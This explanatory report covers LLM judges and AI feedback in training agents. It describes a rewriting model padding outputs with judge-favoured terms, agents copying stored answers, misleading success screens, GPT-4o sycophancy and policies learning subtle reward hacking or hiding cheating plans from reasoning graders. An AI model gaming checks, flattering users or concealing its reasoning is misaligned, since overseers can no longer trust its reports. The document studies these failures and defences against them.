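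One agent had to find clauses that broke a set of rules and explain each problem, and a judge compared its explanations with those of human reviewers. The judge weighted certain standard terms heavily. The model rewriting the agent's instructions responded to this by adding a requirement to start every explanation with a fixed preamble full of those terms. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent was no more precise at finding faulty clauses.

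An error in the labels did more direct damage by leading the rewriting model to delete correct tax rules from the agent's instructions. Software had wrongly marked a contract that lacked required tax clauses as compliant, so the agent lost points for noticing the omission.

#### Tuning the judge on too few examples

Wahi also rewrote a judge's instructions to make its code quality scores match reference scores. The scores matched exactly for 12 of the 15 software directories used for tuning (80%), but for only 28 of the full set of 54 (51.9%). If the full set includes the tuning directories, the scores matched for only 16 of the other 39 (41%).

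The judge had probably overfitted to the small set, but the source of the labels had also changed. Senior engineers had scored the 15 directories, while a model calibrated against the engineers had scored the other 39. The 51.9% therefore mostly measures the judge's agreement with that model's scores.

Four rounds of changes to the judge's rubric and checking procedure didn't improve exact agreement on the full set. Asking the judge for its reasons before its score raised exact agreement from 42.6% to 51.9%. Wahi sees this as evidence that developers should constrain a judge's output instead of only improving its instructions. But the gain is five of the 54 directories, and only three compared with the original instructions.

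#### Fixed rules that can overrule the judge

Wahi proposes to keep the LLM judge but let fixed rules overrule it:

- The agent runs in an isolated environment without access to stored answers. Before this, agents had found old result files and copied the answers, scoring 47 out of 47 on a contract test. In a clean environment, the same set-up scored 68.1%.
- A program rejects new instructions that contain too many changes, tell the agent to read files or break the output format, even if an LLM reviewer approves them.
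- The rewriting model never sees the held-out test cases.
- Each test set includes a case that no honest answer can pass, so a perfect score suggests cheating.
- After each change, the system repeats the tests and restores the old instructions if the pass rate has fallen.

Over roughly 50 rounds, these rules blocked or reversed 13 changes. In six cases, the program and the LLM reviewer had both approved the change, and only the repeated tests revealed the problem. One such change had lowered the pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%.

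The rules work best against cheating that leaves an obvious trace, such as a perfect score. They offer less protection against something like the preamble, which would also improve the score on held-out cases because the same judge scores them. A separate count of correctly identified clauses shows that the agent hasn't improved.

### Evidence that the agent controls

An AI judge sees only a record of an agent's work, whereas it can read a summary in full. In the study by Wang and colleagues, of the 48 phone attempts that most of the GPT-5-mini judges got wrong, seven involved a change that wasn't visible in the screenshots, and eight involved a screen that wrongly suggested success. Screens that wrongly suggested success also explained 17 of the 78 attempts that most Qwen judges got wrong.

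This record can also include the agent's own reasoning. When the judge saw three screenshots, adding the reasoning raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy from 87.1% to 88.8% and left Qwen's unchanged at 83.8%. But an agent that trains against the judge can learn to write reasoning that makes a failed attempt look successful, much like the web agent's false claim about the search filter. Wang and colleagues left the reasoning out when they used their judges as a source of reward.

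Screenshots are harder to fake, but an agent that can type into a notes app could still fill the screen with a convincing confirmation. In Gaia2, the misleading text was part of the action that the verifier had to check.

#### Side effects

Suppose the shopping agent buys the right jacket but also signs the user up for a paid membership. The judge in the phone experiment had instructions to focus on whether the agent achieved the main objective, whatever path it took. A judge with those instructions would probably accept the attempt, and GRPO could then reinforce the sign-up along with the purchase.

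Asking the judge to look for side effects may not be enough, because the web judges that Lù and colleagues tested raised mostly false alarms. Gaia2's verifier avoids this problem by comparing the number of state-changing actions with the number required, so an extra purchase makes the attempt fail. But it also rejects some harmless alternatives, such as sending the same message through a different messaging app from the one in the list of required actions.

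Human raters who see only the record have the same blind spots as an AI judge. A person watching a recording can't see a change that never appeared on the screen, and may also trust the agent's explanation of what it did.

### Judges that inspect the environment

A judge could gather its own evidence instead of relying on the agent's record. For the Lisbon trip, it could open the booking and check the hotel's address. Wang and colleagues mention two systems whose judges do this, *VAGEN* (2026) and *ProRe* (2025), and suggest the approach for cases where a screen only appears to show success. *AJ-Bench* (2026) tests such judges on search, data systems and desktop programs.

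The agent rewarded by AndroidWorld's checking program was the most successful, which is encouraging, although the same program also tested that agent. The experiments described here don't compare an agent trained by an inspecting LLM judge with one trained by a judge that only sees the record, so it isn't clear how much inspection would improve training.

Inspection wouldn't have prevented the Gaia2 exploit. The verifier already had the correct answer and a complete log of the agent's actions, and it failed because an LLM had to interpret text written by the agent. The same problem arises whenever a task's result is an answer or a report.

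An inspecting judge also has to check the right places. If it opens only the order page, it will find the jacket but miss the membership. Comparing complete snapshots of the account from before and after the attempt would reveal both. A developer can take these snapshots on an emulated phone, but a live shop is unlikely to provide them.

The agent has usually acted in the environment before the judge inspects it. Some of the agents in Wahi's early runs could search their workspace and found the stored answers. An agent that can also edit files could change what the judge will read, so the judge should use records that the agent can't alter, such as the shop's own payment log. The judge can also alter the environment while checking it. If it opens an email to check the contents, it may mark the email as read.

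Inspection also takes more compute per verdict. A 300-step run in the phone experiment requires $2\times8\times300=4{,}800$ verdicts, and an inspecting judge might need several actions for each. A developer mainly concerned about false rewards could screen every attempt with a judge that does not inspect, then inspect only the attempts it accepts. If the first judge accepted 30%, 1,440 attempts would need inspection. Successes it wrongly rejected would still go unrewarded, so the first judge needs to be lenient.

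## Developers' reports: AI feedback in released models

Model developers seldom publish experiments like the one with the phone agents, in which only the source of the reward changed. They publish technical reports, system cards (documents that describe a model and its pre-release tests) and, when something goes wrong, accounts of the incident. These documents can show which methods a developer relies on at full scale, although the developer chooses what to disclose. They rarely show how much AI feedback contributed, because a released model has been through many kinds of training and the developer usually has no version trained without the AI judge for comparison.

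Developers mostly keep the proportions of human and AI labels secret. Lambert writes in his textbook chapter *Preference Data* that the exact balance in the latest models is unknown. In another chapter, *Synthetic Data & Distillation*, he writes that no study has focused on the best balance across a broad range of tasks.

### Anthropic, NVIDIA and Cursor

Lambert calls Anthropic's Constitutional AI the earliest documented large-scale use of synthetic data for RLHF and says that Anthropic uses it for its Claude models. In the 2022 version, a model compared chat answers for harmlessness and people compared them for helpfulness. It didn't cover agent tasks. Developers now more commonly have the judge explain its reasoning before it chooses, instead of taking the label from its output probabilities.

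According to Lambert, NVIDIA's Nemotron models learn from both LLM feedback and human preference data from Scale AI, which sells labelled data. NVIDIA has also released two of the largest recent human preference datasets, HelpSteer2-Preference and HelpSteer3-Preference. But as of 2026, no developer of an open model had published all of its human preference data together with the method used to collect it, so outsiders can't repeat the training with one kind of label removed.

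Cursor, a programming software company, uses an AI judge on an agent's trajectories. Its coding model, Composer 2.5, started from Kimi K2.5, an open model from Moonshot AI. During reinforcement learning, the model reviews trajectories with a prompt that lists common bugs. When it finds a bug, it inserts a hint into the trajectory instead of giving the whole attempt a low score. Training then moves the model's behaviour without the hint towards its behaviour with it. Lambert calls this *on-policy self-distillation*, because the same model is both teacher and student, and the teacher's only advantage is the hint.

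One way to implement this gives each token $a_t$ its own advantage:

$$A_t=\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t,\text{hint})-\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)$$

where $s_t$ is everything that came before the token. Suppose a coding agent overwrites a settings file without reading it first. To keep the example simple, treat the command as a single token. Without a hint, the model gave this command a probability of 0.40. With a hint to check the existing settings, it gives the command 0.05, so the advantage is $\log(0.05/0.40)=-2.08$ and the command becomes less likely. If the agent had instead chosen to read the file, and the hint raised the probability of that command from 0.10 to 0.50, the advantage would have been +1.61. Tokens whose probability the hint hardly changes get an advantage near zero.

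This partly solves the credit assignment problem, because the update focuses on the decisions that the hint affects, whereas basic GRPO spreads it evenly over the attempt. But if the judge inserts bad advice, the model learns to behave as if it had received that advice. Cursor combines this training with other objectives, such as whether the code is correct, so we can't tell from Composer 2.5's performance how much the hints contributed.

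Researchers have released several models trained just for judging, but Lambert reports that few documented training recipes use them. Leading general models already get extensive training as judges, because their developers and customers use them that way. He thinks a specialised judge is generally worth the effort only for tasks that involve a lot of private information.

### OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

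In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because the model had become too eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains which parts of the training the company suspected of causing this behaviour.

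OpenAI first fine-tunes its models on responses written by people or existing models, then uses reinforcement learning with several reward signals. These signals reflect whether responses are correct, helpful and safe, whether users like them, and whether they follow the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. OpenAI doesn't say which signals come from an AI judge. In the system card for o3 and o4-mini, it says the models can reason about its safety policies when they answer a potentially unsafe prompt, but this doesn't establish who or what graded them during training.

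The April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

An invented example shows how the weights given to two signals can change which answer training favors. Suppose a user describes a poor business plan. The primary signal scores a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the prediction from user ratings is 0.5 for the candid answer and 0.9 for the flattering one. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight and the user-rating signal 20%, the candid answer wins by 0.74 to 0.66. With weights of 60% and 40%, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68, so training pushes the policy toward flattery even though neither signal's scores have changed.

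User ratings are human feedback, but users rate one answer at a time, whereas paid raters compare answers. Users also write the prompts, so they may want to hear, for example, that their plan is good. Lambert mentions an open question, inspired by the researcher John Schulman, about whether the person who writes a prompt should also label the answers, since separating the two jobs might reduce sycophancy. Developers can't separate them when they collect thumbs ratings, because the user does both.

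#### Why testing missed the problem

OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, but none of the evaluations it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI also gave the update to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. These results were positive too, but they included thumbs ratings, the same kind of feedback the update had been trained to improve. The same problem arises when an AI judge supplies the training labels and then grades the result. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it because users seemed to like it.

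On the Sunday after the release, OpenAI changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage, and the next day began restoring the previous version. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term user satisfaction. It later promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when the user data look good.

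The incident is good evidence that human feedback can reward the wrong behaviour in a widely used product. The size of the effect is less certain, because OpenAI changed several things at once and gave only an early assessment of the cause. For example, it found that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations sometimes made sycophancy worse. OpenAI also doesn't say whether the primary signal came from people, a model or both, so the incident doesn't show whether AI labels would have done better.

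### A reward that favoured goblins

Another reward led OpenAI's models to talk about goblins. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to "Nerdy", an optional ChatGPT personality. The company had meant to reward a playful style, but it gave unusually high rewards to metaphors that mentioned creatures.

The habit grew slowly, with no drop in evaluation scores or jump in training measures. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. Users' complaints that the model was too familiar led to a check, and a safety researcher who had noticed the mentions of these creatures asked colleagues to include them. After GPT-5.4, a second investigation found that the Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. On average, a Nerdy response therefore contained about 78 times as many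 of these mentions as other responses did.

To find the cause, OpenAI compared outputs from the same training tasks with and without the words "goblin" and "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the Nerdy reward gave higher scores to the outputs with these words. Wang, Hao and colleagues deliberately added a similar bonus for certain words in their experiment, but in this case nobody knew about the bonus.

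OpenAI had applied this reward only when the model used the Nerdy personality. Yet as mentions of creatures increased in those outputs, they increased by nearly the same proportion in outputs without the personality. OpenAI then used some model outputs for supervised fine-tuning, which gave the habit another way to spread. It found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

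To fix this, OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 was already in training before the company found the cause, and it mentioned goblins even more often than GPT-5.4, although it never had the Nerdy personality. So OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its coding agent, telling the model not to mention them. A developer who removes a faulty reward may therefore also have to find and remove the outputs that the reward has already shaped.

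OpenAI doesn't say whether a language model produced the Nerdy reward, so the episode isn't a confirmed failure of AI feedback. A reward model trained on the choices of people who liked occasional mentions of goblins could also have caused it. Either way, a reader comparing two answers would have little reason to object to a single mention. The fault became obvious only after the same small preference had affected a great many answers.

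### Keeping the reasoning away from the grader

An agent can also cheat more deliberately, for example by tampering with a test instead of solving the task. In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) cite the system cards of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 as evidence that recent leading models engage in reward hacking. One remedy is to have an LLM judge reduce the reward when it detects cheating, but the policy may then learn to cheat in ways the judge doesn't notice.

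Suppose honest attempts at a hard task succeed 30% of the time and earn a reward of 1 when they do. A judge catches 90% of crude cheating and 10% of subtle cheating, and cheating earns 0 if caught and 1 otherwise. The average reward is then 0.3 for honest work, 0.1 for crude cheating and 0.9 for subtle cheating. Training therefore discourages crude cheating but strongly reinforces subtle cheating if the policy finds it. Hu and colleagues cite cases in which policies learned to impersonate the judge or bypass it through actions in their environment.

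The problem is especially awkward when the judge can read the agent's *chain of thought*, the step-by-step reasoning it writes before acting. For example, the Lisbon travel agent might write, "I can't find a central hotel, so I'll book the one at the airport and call it central." A judge that reads this can reduce the reward. The agent can avoid the penalty by describing hotels accurately or by misdescribing them without writing down the plan. If it learns to leave out the plan, the developer loses the clearest evidence of cheating.

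In September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning, about two months after its agents had attacked the company Hugging Face during an evaluation. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that, under the guidelines, automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that models don't learn to evade monitoring of it. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI calls the guidelines initial and expects them to change. They describe what OpenAI thinks developers should do, not necessarily how all of its own graders already work. "Automated graders" can include ordinary programs as well as LLM judges.

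If the reasoning is hidden from the grader, the grader no longer gives extra reward for reasoning that merely looks innocent. Training still affects the reasoning, since rewarding a successful deception also makes the reasoning behind it more likely. The grader also has less evidence of cheating. A separate monitor can still read the reasoning and alert a person, provided that the developer doesn't use its verdict as a reward.

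The guidelines also recommend using AI agents and human review to clean the training tasks, so that the policy has fewer chances to earn reward by cheating. They recommend adjusting graders to penalise attempts to exploit the test environment as well. This adjustment carries the risk Hu and colleagues describe.

Hu and colleagues' alternative, GRAFT, confines what the model learns from detected cheating to a small, separate set of parameters, which the developer removes after training. In their experiments, this prevented reward hacking, including kinds that the monitors couldn't detect, while the model still learned the intended task. This may be because detected and undetected cheating relied on some of the same parameters. They tested only small models and simple monitors, and don't say that any released model was trained with GRAFT.

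### Why laboratories still buy human labels

Human preference data is slow and expensive to buy. Lambert gives the example of a fairly small contract worth about $500,000, with weekly deliveries over six weeks. At his estimated prices, that would buy roughly 50,000 to 500,000 comparisons, which an AI judge could label for less than a hundredth of the cost.

Developers also discard some of the human labels. The share is larger in the first weeks of a contract, which are partly spent clarifying the instructions. Teams hope to see the model improve by the fourth or fifth week. Lambert also describes suppliers that did not deliver what they had promised until the customer threatened legal or financial action.

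Timing is another difficulty with human feedback, because preference pairs become outdated as the policy changes. Suppliers plan their workforce weeks or months ahead, and developers have to book experts in subjects such as mathematics and coding well in advance. If the new model isn't ready when the raters are, the developer may have to pay them to compare answers from a model it no longer wants to improve. An AI judge can be run whenever the new model is ready.

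Laboratories still buy human labels. Lambert says they do so because people are still needed for problems at the limit of what models can do, although models now write most example answers better than people. He also suggests that human labels may give a developer finer control over how a product behaves, including its personality, but he presents this as a hypothesis that nobody has studied.

The public evidence that human labels are worth their price is thin. Meta described 14 stages of collecting preference data for Llama 2, its 2023 model, and NVIDIA still mixes human labels with AI feedback. Continued spending suggests that laboratories expect a benefit, but it doesn't prove there is one. Lambert thinks millions of dollars have probably gone on data that never reached a final model. More direct support comes from experiments like *RLTHF*, in which adding human labels for a small, well-chosen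 share of pairs gave better results than using GPT-4o's labels alone. Lambert also reads the later research as favouring having people label the difficult cases and a model label most of the rest.

Human labels also have biases. Besides length and sycophancy, Lambert lists formatting habits and *prefix bias*, in which the opening of an answer influences the choice too much. He considers length and formatting the easier ones to detect and reduce, while developers often don't think to cover sycophancy in the raters' instructions.

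Lambert recommends that a team starting out try AI feedback first, and expects that the team will probably add human feedback as its operation grows. Much of the other human work that developers now buy is writing prompts and solving very hard tasks. Prompt writers influence the result before any judge sees an answer, because they decide which situations the model will practise.
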